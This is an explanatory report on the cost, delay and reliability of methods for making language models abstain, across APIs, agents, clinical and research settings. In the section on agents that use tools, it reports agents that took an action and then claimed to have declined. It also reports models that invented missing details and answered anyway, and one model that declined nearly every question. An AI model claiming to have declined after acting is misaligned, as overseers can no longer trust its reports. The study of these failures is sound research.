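OpenAI has withdrawn token probabilities from its strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't supply them. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting them from any model in the family unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none", which makes it answer without reasoning first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. An operator could have Astra write an answer and Luna compute P(True) for it, though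 the score would then reflect the smaller model's knowledge.

Anthropic has an interface for software written for OpenAI's models. According to an older version of its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, the interface ignores requests for token probabilities and returns only one answer per request. The newer version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, states that most unsupported settings produce no error message, so a program may not detect that the probabilities are missing.

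Google's OpenAI-compatible interface also rejected a request for token probabilities. Jiri_Podivin asked why on Google's developer forum, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, and learned that the interface didn't yet support them for Gemini. Google's own interface may differ, so an operator should check whether it supports them for the exact model.

Sampling works with all three providers because it needs only text, but operators have less control over it than researchers did. The semantic entropy experiments raised the randomness for the samples and lowered it for the main answer, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't let an operator do either. Claude 4.7 and later models accept only the default value for top_p, one of the usual randomness settings, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of the same documentation.

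Fine-tuning is even harder to access. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. The service never covered the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported, and a user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that only GPT-4.1 models allowed supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini allowed reinforcement learning.

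Customers can fine-tune Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced that customers could train Haiku, now several generations old, on their own examples. Shankaran, who founded the software company CallSphere, writes that it was still the only Claude model customers could tune in 2026. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* also lists several of Amazon's own Nova models. Google has offered tuning for some older Gemini models through its cloud platform, but availability depends on the model.

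Training a model to abstain usually requires open weights. The hardware can be modest. Terven and colleagues did all their work on Qwen3-14B using a single NVIDIA GB10 chip and about 128 GB of memory. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Access to the weights also let them read the model's scores for "True" and "False" directly.

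### Setting up

Anyone can add a scoring rule to a prompt in a minute, but an operator has to test the wording on a particular model to know what it will do. Zong and colleagues found that the same permission to say "I don't know" made Llama 3 8B abstain on nearly every PopQA question, while GPT-5 mini still answered 29% of them and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70%. An operator can count abstentions without an answer key, but needs one to check whether the model abstains on the right questions.

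The test set can't be very small either. If a prompt leads the model to answer 60% of questions and 15% of those answers are wrong, its utility at a penalty of L = 3 is 0.51 − 3 × 0.09 = 0.24. The 95% interval is about 0.08 to 0.40 with 200 labelled questions, and 0.14 to 0.34 with 500. Higher penalties require more questions because a few errors can then change the score substantially.

An external threshold also needs labelled questions for calibration. Terven and colleagues used 500. If a person takes a minute to check each answer, 500 answers take more than eight hours. An operator can use the same questions to compare several wordings or scores, but should set some aside for the final test, because the winning option will look better than it is on the questions used to choose it.

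Training adds computing time. Terven and colleagues' twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.68 hours in total, or about two hours each, and their three selector runs took 1.88 hours, or about 38 minutes each.

These figures overstate the selector's advantage because they exclude the time needed to prepare the original model's answers, which the selector learns from. Preparing them took another 1.75 hours, and calibrating each selector took about five minutes. A developer who trained only one selector and did all the preparation for it would need about 2.5 hours, slightly more than one reinforcement-learning run. The preparation time may include answers used for testing, so the true total could be lower.

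Two hours is also near the low end for reinforcement learning. Each run generated 12,096 replies of at most 32 tokens, or under 400,000 tokens. If the model had reasoned for 2,000 tokens before each reply, the total would have been over 24 million. Even with short replies, a timing check projected 89 hours for the whole study, above the target of 80, so Terven and colleagues halved the number of questions per run from the planned 1,008.

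Testing also took less time for the selectors, about 7 minutes each compared with 33 minutes for each model given the threshold in its prompt. A selector scores each answer once, and the operator can then try any threshold on that score. The prompted models have to answer every question again whenever the threshold changes.

### Cost per question

Providers charge by the token, and charge more for output than for input. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The table applies those prices to a short question, with assumed token counts chosen to show the proportions.

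| Step | Tokens per question | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 100 in, 200 out | $2.20 |
| Adding a scoring rule | 100 in | $0.20 |
| Asking for verbal confidence in the same reply | 50 in, 10 out | $0.20 |
| One P(True) pass | 350 in, 1 out | $0.71 |
| Ten more answers | 1,000 in, 2,000 out | $22.00 |
| Grouping the ten by meaning | 1,800–9,000 in, 18–90 out | $3.78–$18.90 |

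A scoring rule adds about 9% to the cost of an answer, while ten samples multiply the cost by eleven. Most of the sampling methods described earlier use five to eleven answers per question, so ten is near the top of the range. Grouping the sampled answers can cost nearly as much as generating them. Ten answers require nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison can require a check in both directions, for a total of 18 to 90 checks. GPT-6 Luna charges a twentieth of Sol's prices, so using it for the checks would bring their cost below $1 per thousand questions. Answers that are numbers or option letters avoid this cost.

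Each sample costs more with a reasoning model, because the provider bills the reasoning as output even if the user never sees it. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning, one answer per question would cost $22.20 per thousand questions instead of the $2.20 in the table, and ten more would cost $222. Reusing one piece of reasoning and sampling only the final line wouldn't help, because the model would mostly repeat the conclusion it had already reached. A P(True) pass still costs $0.71 because it reads only the question and the finished answer, provided that the scoring model doesn't reason as well.

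Settings that make a model do more work per answer also raise the cost of sampling. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a "pro mode" that does extra work before giving a single answer, and OpenAI charges for all the tokens it uses. Anyone sampling ten answers in that mode would pay for the extra work ten times.

Long documents in the prompt also make each sample more expensive. If each request to GPT-6.1 Sol includes 5,000 tokens of retrieved text, processing that text for ten samples costs $0.10 per question. If the provider caches the text after the first request, the cost falls to about $0.017. But the other nine requests may then have to wait for the first, which is slower than sending all ten at once.

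### Delay

Stated scoring rules and trained abstention add almost no delay. Sampling ten answers need not take ten times as long as sampling one, because the samples can run in parallel, but the program has to wait for the slowest. If 10% of reasoning runs take more than 30 seconds, the chance that at least one of ten runs does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

P(True), a learned selector and the grouping step in semantic entropy can run only after the model has finished answering. These checks are usually short, but the program can't show the user the answer word by word as it is generated, because it might still withhold it. OpenAI's Decisions API, which returns answers in a fixed format from GPT-6 Luna, may suit such checks, since OpenAI says it is ten times as fast as its standard interface.

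Some methods that save money add delay. A sampler that stops once it has enough answers must check the early ones before requesting more. Wu and colleagues' three prompts also run one after another, as do the models in a Reinforced Hesitation cascade.

Providers limit parallel requests too. GPT-6 Astra's lowest paid tier allows 500 requests a minute, enough for about 45 questions if each needs eleven answers.

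An operator who can wait pays less. OpenAI charges half price for GPT-6 Astra requests sent as a batch. For several newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, it offers 30% off for a two-hour completion window and 40% off for an eight-hour one. Sampling is therefore cheaper for an overnight job than for a live conversation, though ten answers at 40% off still cost as much as six at full price.

### Replacing the model

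Commercial models don't stay available for long. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. It will shut down GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which appear in many of the experiments above, on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after their release. OpenAI recommends running representative requests on both the old and the new model before switching.

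With a prompt, the operator keeps the text but has to test it again. With an external threshold, the operator keeps the code but has to score the labelled questions again and fit a new calibration curve. The answer key stays valid in both cases unless the facts have changed.

Fine-tuning takes the most work when the underlying model is replaced, because the developer has to repeat the training on the new model and replace labels such as R-Tuning's. OpenAI retires tuned models together with their base models, and will shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. A version of GPT-4.1 tuned in early December 2026 would run for about six weeks at most.

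Access to token probabilities can change while a model's name stays the same. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported that requests for token probabilities on GPT-5.2 had worked and then began to fail. A filter that computes P(True) from those probabilities would then stop working. An operator who holds the weights of an open model keeps access to the probabilities and can keep using the same version for as long as it is useful.

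### When training pays for itself

Training has a large initial cost and then needs only one answer per question, while sampling costs little to set up but pays for several answers every time. Let F be the cost of training, c the price of one answer, and k the number of answers that the sampling method needs. After N questions, the trained model has cost F + Nc and the sampling method has cost Nkc. The two are equal when

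F + Nc = Nkc, so N = F / ((k − 1)c).

Take F = $500, k = 10 and c = $0.002, which is the price of 200 output tokens on GPT-6 Sol. Training then pays for itself after 500 / (9 × 0.002), or about 27,800 questions. The result depends heavily on what the trained model replaces:

| Method replaced | Extra cost per question | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers with 2,000 tokens of reasoning each | $0.198 | about 2,500 |
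| Ten short answers | $0.018 | about 27,800 |
| Two short answers, as in a consistency check | $0.002 | 250,000 |
| One answer and a P(True) pass | $0.0007 | about 700,000 |

Training can quickly become cheaper than repeated sampling with a reasoning model, but takes a very long time to become cheaper than a single scoring pass.

The formula assumes that the price per answer is the same for the trained model. It also counts all of F as an extra cost, although the sampling method needs labelled questions too. Only the difference in set-up cost should count, so the break-even point comes earlier than the formula gives.

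Lower prices raise the break-even point. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026. If c fell by the same percentage, from $0.002 to $0.0004, the break-even point against ten short answers would rise to about 139,000 questions.

The operator may never break even if the model has to be retrained too soon. If the model lasts sixteen months, as GPT-5 did, the operator needs about 1,740 questions a month to recover the $500 retraining cost before paying it again.

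The sum also leaves out any difference in quality, which can easily outweigh the computing bill. Suppose each wrong answer costs the operator $1 in complaints and corrections. If the trained model lets through two more errors per hundred questions than the sampling method, those errors cost $0.02 per question, which is more than the $0.018 it saves on computing, so it never pays for itself. If a person has to handle each abstention at a cost of $2, withholding one more correct answer per hundred questions also costs $0.02 per question.

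## In which settings is each approach practical?

The best way to get a model to abstain depends on the setting. Most comparisons so far used questions that have a correct answer, but users also ask questions that have none, or leave out a detail needed to answer. Some want a long report instead of a single fact, and some give the model tools and let it act.

### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into a test of abstention. It covers six reasons to abstain: nobody knows the answer, the question assumes something false, the answer has changed since the model's training, it depends on personal opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight.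 The model should abstain or ask for the weight, however much it knows about prednisone. Some of the maths and science questions are ordinary problems with everything before the final question deleted.

A test of 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

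Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that training them to reason made them worse at abstaining. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even in maths and science. The reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but the model then made up the missing detail and answered anyway. A system prompt describing the situations that call for abstention helped both kinds of model without significantly reducing precision, the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions.

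Kirichenko and colleagues report that precision is generally high, but an operator should still check it. On Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a ready-made version of the test, Llama 3.1 8B has a precision of only 54%, so nearly half of its abstentions were on questions it should have answered.

Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 still have trouble abstaining when prompted to. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested six model families with a prompt that warned of missing information and told the model to abstain if it found any. The reasoning versions were less accurate at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to notice what was missing. Rewarding several small models for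 stopping at that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened their reasoning by 44%.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) shows the same effect within one commercial model, using questions about material published after the models' training. Without access to documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly abstained on 45% of these questions with reasoning turned off and 7% with reasoning turned on.

When the answer should be in a supplied passage, commercial models are much better at abstaining than open models without extra training. *SAGE-QA* (2026) used SQuAD 2.0, which pairs passages with questions, some of which the passages don't answer. Claude answered 8.5% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 11.3%, while the open models answered 29% to 51%.

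*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Every question had an "I abstain" option, and in half the trials a wrong option replaced the correct one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of questions when the correct option was present and 74% when it was missing. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained when the correct option was present. On average, removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points. The increase should be small on obscure questions, because a model that can't identify the correct option can't detect its removal. Many of Astra's abstentions with the correct option present may therefore have been sensible.

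### Why a confidence score may miss a false premise

A confidence score estimates whether an answer is correct, not whether the question has one. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Confidence based on token probabilities distinguished correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 64% to 84%, but answerable from unanswerable questions with only 54% to 67%.

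On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false premise, those figures fell to between 50% and 58%, close to chance. P(True) did no better, but probes trained on the models' hidden states reached 69% to 73%. The models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. Wagner didn't test sampling methods, but a model that accepts the premise every time may well give consistent answers, which those methods would treat as reliable.

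Telling a model to check the premise isn't enough, because a model given that instruction wrongly challenged 57% of the questions with sound premises. Using the instruction only when a probe flagged a question tripled the share of challenges that were justified, but the probe requires access to the model's hidden states.

An operator without that access can first ask the model whether a term exists. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models made something up 33% of the time when asked what a non-existent term meant, but only 16% of the time when asked whether it existed. The models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones, so the operator has to test both kinds of term.

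*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a model running on users' own devices declined 0.7% of answerable questions but invented answers to 69% of questions with a false premise. Testing the model only on answerable questions would not reveal this problem.

### Fixed and varying stakes

If all errors are about equally harmful, an operator can use a single fixed threshold. The operator can either train the model with the corresponding penalty for wrong answers or use labelled questions to set an external threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets an external threshold much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did, using any uncertainty score. Its method picks the most permissive threshold whose upper confidence limit on the error rate stays within the target.

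When stakes vary between requests, an external threshold is easier to use, because the program can apply a different t each time. Stating a different penalty in the prompt has little effect on most models, and the attempts described earlier to train a single model to handle every penalty had mostly disappointing results.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, had more success. They start from the form of the scoring rule that pays t for an abstention. Because standard reinforcement learning can leave a model stuck on abstaining every time, they instead maximise

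(1 − t) log(chance of a correct answer) + t log(1 − chance of an error).

The first logarithm goes to negative infinity as the chance of a correct answer approaches zero, so training still strongly pushes a model that always abstains towards solving the problem.

Researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems with five instructions, ranging from always attempting an answer (t = 0) to avoiding guesses (t = 0.8). On AIME, a hard maths competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

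This is a much larger response than earlier attempts achieved, but the model's accuracy falls short of the stated threshold. With 79.1% wrong at t = 0, at most 20.9% were right, so at most 17.8% were right at t = 0.8. At that setting, therefore, no more than two thirds of the model's answers were correct, while the threshold calls for 80%. At the matching penalty of L = 4, its utility is at best 0.178 − 4 × 0.089 = −0.18, so always abstaining would score higher. AIME may be harder than the training problems, which could explain the shortfall. An operator could still use the five instructions, but would have to measure the error rate each one produces.

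### Unfamiliar questions

A threshold calibrated on one set of questions can be wrong for another, as happened between TriviaQA and PopQA. Similarly, Wagner's probes reached 97% to 99% on the dataset used to train them, but only 65% to 70% on the Reddit questions. Much of the higher result came from the wording of the questions, since a simple program that only counted the words in each question reached 87%.

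Evidence is mixed on whether trained abstention transfers. Wen and colleagues cite one team that found abstention to be a general skill and another that found it didn't carry over well to new subjects or models. They also cite experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning made models refuse too much and forget other abilities, while LoRA reduced both problems.

Arora and colleagues' maths model did respond to its instructions on AbstentionBench. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 at t = 0.2 to 0.68 at t = 0.8, compared with 0.59 for a standard model of the same size. But on a set where half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines every question has an F1 of 0.67 (100% recall and 50% precision). The rise shows that the caution transferred, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model became better at choosing when to abstain.

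*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on just 656 factual questions, all of which had answers. Training one model took 107 GPU-hours. The method encourages abstention more strongly on questions the model usually gets wrong. On questions with unknown answers, it had a higher F1 than three commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. But it beat TruthRL, the method it modifies, on only 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets, and each result came from a single training run.

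Neither a model trained to abstain nor a calibrated threshold is safe to use on unfamiliar questions without a new test. For that test, a few hundred recent user questions with checked answers are more useful than a much larger public dataset on other subjects.

### Long answers

A report with 40 factual claims, each 95% likely to be correct, has only a 13% chance of containing no errors if errors are independent. A program that required 75% confidence that a whole report was correct would withhold this one, even though about 38 of its claims are correct.

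Claim-level methods split a text into separate claims and score each one. Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to work this way. A model turns each claim into questions and answers them several times without seeing the original text, and a program measures how much the answers differ in meaning. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, checking a 40-claim report with ten short answers per claim would cost about $0.88, not counting the cost of grouping the answers by meaning. If the report cites sources, a model can instead compare each claim with the cited passage. Reading 1,000 tokens of source text per claim would cost about $0.08 for all 40 claims.

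The program then needs a way to handle doubtful claims. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) proposes making a doubtful claim less specific before considering whether to delete it. For example, evidence that doesn't support "the bridge opened in March 1932" may still support "the bridge opened in the 1930s". The method uses one threshold for keeping the precise version and another for keeping the vague one.

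To choose the two thresholds, the program counts the unsupported claims that each pair would let through on labelled examples. It then computes an upper confidence limit on the true rate and rejects any pair whose limit is too high. If two of 100 claims are unsupported, the 95% upper limit is about 6%. This calculation treats claims as independent, but one bad source can produce several errors in the same report, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

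*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a method that breaks a scientific claim or biomedical question into the conditions that must hold, checks each against evidence, and abstains if confidence in the result is too low. Unlike a score for the whole answer, this can show which condition lacks support.

Claim-level abstention has produced modest results so far. The system in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) withheld a verdict on 6 of 95 claims, three of them true and three false. On the other 89, it was only about as accurate as the best method that judged all 95. The main argument for claim-level abstention is therefore the amount of correct text lost when a model withholds a whole answer.

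### Medical questions

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested open and commercial models on medical multiple-choice questions from MedQA and AMBOSS. It used four versions of each question: the original, one with an option to abstain, one with an essential detail removed, and one with both changes. It measured uncertainty by how many options a model had to list to include the right one 90% of the time.

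Adding an option to abstain raised uncertainty much more than removing an essential detail from the question did. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference to abstention. Machcha and colleagues conclude that explicit options to abstain make models safer, but the result is also worrying, because a missing symptom is a better reason to abstain than an extra answer option. Some of the added uncertainty may also come from the longer list of options.

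Accuracy was lower when the lists were longer, so list length could help decide which answers need review. But computing it requires token probabilities, so Machcha and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models.

In the earlier MedQA results, some models never abstained, whatever the stated penalty, while one trained model declined nearly every question. None of these studies compares all three approaches on the same clinical questions, and an exam question with listed options is much more clearly defined than a real consultation.

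### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a booking system or a bank account. It can do harm before it gives an answer. For example, an agent told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one may cancel the flight before finding that the next one has no window seats left.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single change, and the agent should carry out one and decline or ask for clarification on the other. The models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should carry out and 59% of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Several of the models now have successors.

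In 74% of failures where the problem appeared only during the task, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output and carried on. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for abstention, the agent took the action and then claimed to have declined. The models were no more likely to abstain when a task would change something than when the task was only to provide information.

A confidence score on an agent's final message comes too late to prevent actions the agent can't undo. A program should block each such action until the agent has verified the conditions for it or a person has approved it.

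In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a defensive prompt raised average abstention on unsuitable instructions to robots from 12% to 82% for GPT 5.4 Mini and from 19% to 92% for Gemini Robotics. Those rates don't measure how often the same prompt would stop a robot from doing a reasonable task.

Training a model to abstain may even improve its performance. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which uncovering a mine ends the game. When stopping safely earned no more than hitting a mine, the model won 67% of games and hit a mine in 17%. When stopping safely earned half the reward of a win, it won 77% and hit a mine in 6%. They suggest that caution leads to safer positions from which the model can still win. Standard reinforcement learning with the same reward produced a model that never won. Minesweeper has simple rules and a clear safe action, so this result may not carry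 over to office work.

### A small firm using a model through an API

For an online shop whose chatbot answers questions from product manuals, the best starting point is a prompt that offers "I don't know" as a reply and lists when to use it, such as when the customer hasn't given a model number or the manual doesn't mention a feature. The prompt should also tell the chatbot to give a few candidate answers with probabilities, and a short program should withhold any answer whose probability is below a cut-off.

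This needs only text access, adds little to the cost of an answer, and doesn't rely on the model responding to the size of a penalty. The firm should set the cut-off using a few hundred past questions, including some that the manuals can't answer, because the confidence score may fail to flag those.

The choice of model may matter more than the wording of the prompt. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that on AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have replaced both, but such gaps make it worth testing several models. Inspect Evals offers a shortened AbstentionBench of 2,104 questions. Running it with short replies would cost about $5 per model at GPT-6 Sol's prices, plus the cost of grading.

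If an error such as a wrong voltage could be expensive, a firm should ask the model the question twice and withhold the answer if the two replies disagree. If the firm has no labelled questions, it should start with the prompt alone, since an uncalibrated cut-off could easily be wrong.

### A high-volume service that owns its weights

A company that answers millions of software questions with its own open model can afford training and probably needs it, because untuned open models often answered the unanswerable questions in SAGE-QA. It should train the model to answer well, then train one probe to predict whether an answer is correct and another to predict whether the question has an answer. The probes use values the model already computes, so they add almost no computation per question, and the company can change either probe's threshold without retraining the model.

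Wagner's results support using two thresholds. The aim was to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and keep the wrong-answer rate on answerable ones at or below 50%. On Llama 3.1 8B, two thresholds met both limits and kept 75% of the correct answers, while a single confidence threshold kept 31%. The 50% limit is very loose, and stricter limits would require a more accurate model.

If every error carried the same high penalty, training the model directly to abstain could work better, as it did for Reinforced Hesitation on maths. If the company expected to replace its base model every few months, or had few labelled questions, it should use a calibrated score such as P(True), which would avoid most of the retraining.

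### A clinical question tool with human review

Suppose a hospital tool drafts answers to clinicians' drug questions, and a pharmacist can review them. Abstaining then means sending a question to the pharmacist, so the threshold t depends on the penalty assigned to a review. If the penalty for an unreviewed error is 200 times that for a review, Chow's rejection penalty is 1/200, and t = 1 − 0.005 = 99.5%.

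The hospital can't easily verify such a threshold. To be 95% confident that no more than 0.5% of released answers are wrong, it would need to check about 600 of them and find no errors. Until then, the pharmacist should review every answer, and the tool should use its confidence score only to flag those that need the closest attention.

Before drafting an answer, the tool should also check for missing information in a separate step. It could prompt the model to list the patient details the answer depends on and say whether the question includes them. This step is important because models responded weakly when Machcha and colleagues removed essential details.

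Once a hospital has checked enough answers on one narrow topic, such as standard doses of common drugs, it could automatically release new answers on that topic when the model's confidence is above a calibrated threshold. A new model or a different patient group would require another round of full review.

### A research assistant that writes long reports

An assistant that searches for documents and writes reports should decide whether to abstain on each claim separately. It should compare each claim with its cited passage and keep the claim if the passage supports it. If not, it should make the claim less specific where possible and otherwise delete it. It should then recheck the conclusions, since a deleted claim may have supported one of them. It should decline to write the report only if it finds no usable evidence on the main question.

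More searching doesn't remove the need for this check. DeclineCraft compared a single search with repeated searches:

| Model | Correct abstention, one search | Correct abstention, repeated searches | Answer accuracy, one search | Answer accuracy, repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 52.7% | 73.9% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 84.0% | 56.8% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 73.7% | 62.0% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
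| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 66.7% | 76.2% | 76.4% |

Repeated searches made all four slightly more accurate but less likely to abstain when they should have, possibly because more searches turn up more material that seems relevant but doesn't answer the question.

An assistant with no documents to check its answer against has to use repeated sampling, which takes more compute and misses errors that the model makes consistently. A second model from another developer would catch some of those errors. For a two-sentence summary, a single decision about whether to abstain from the whole answer is usually enough.
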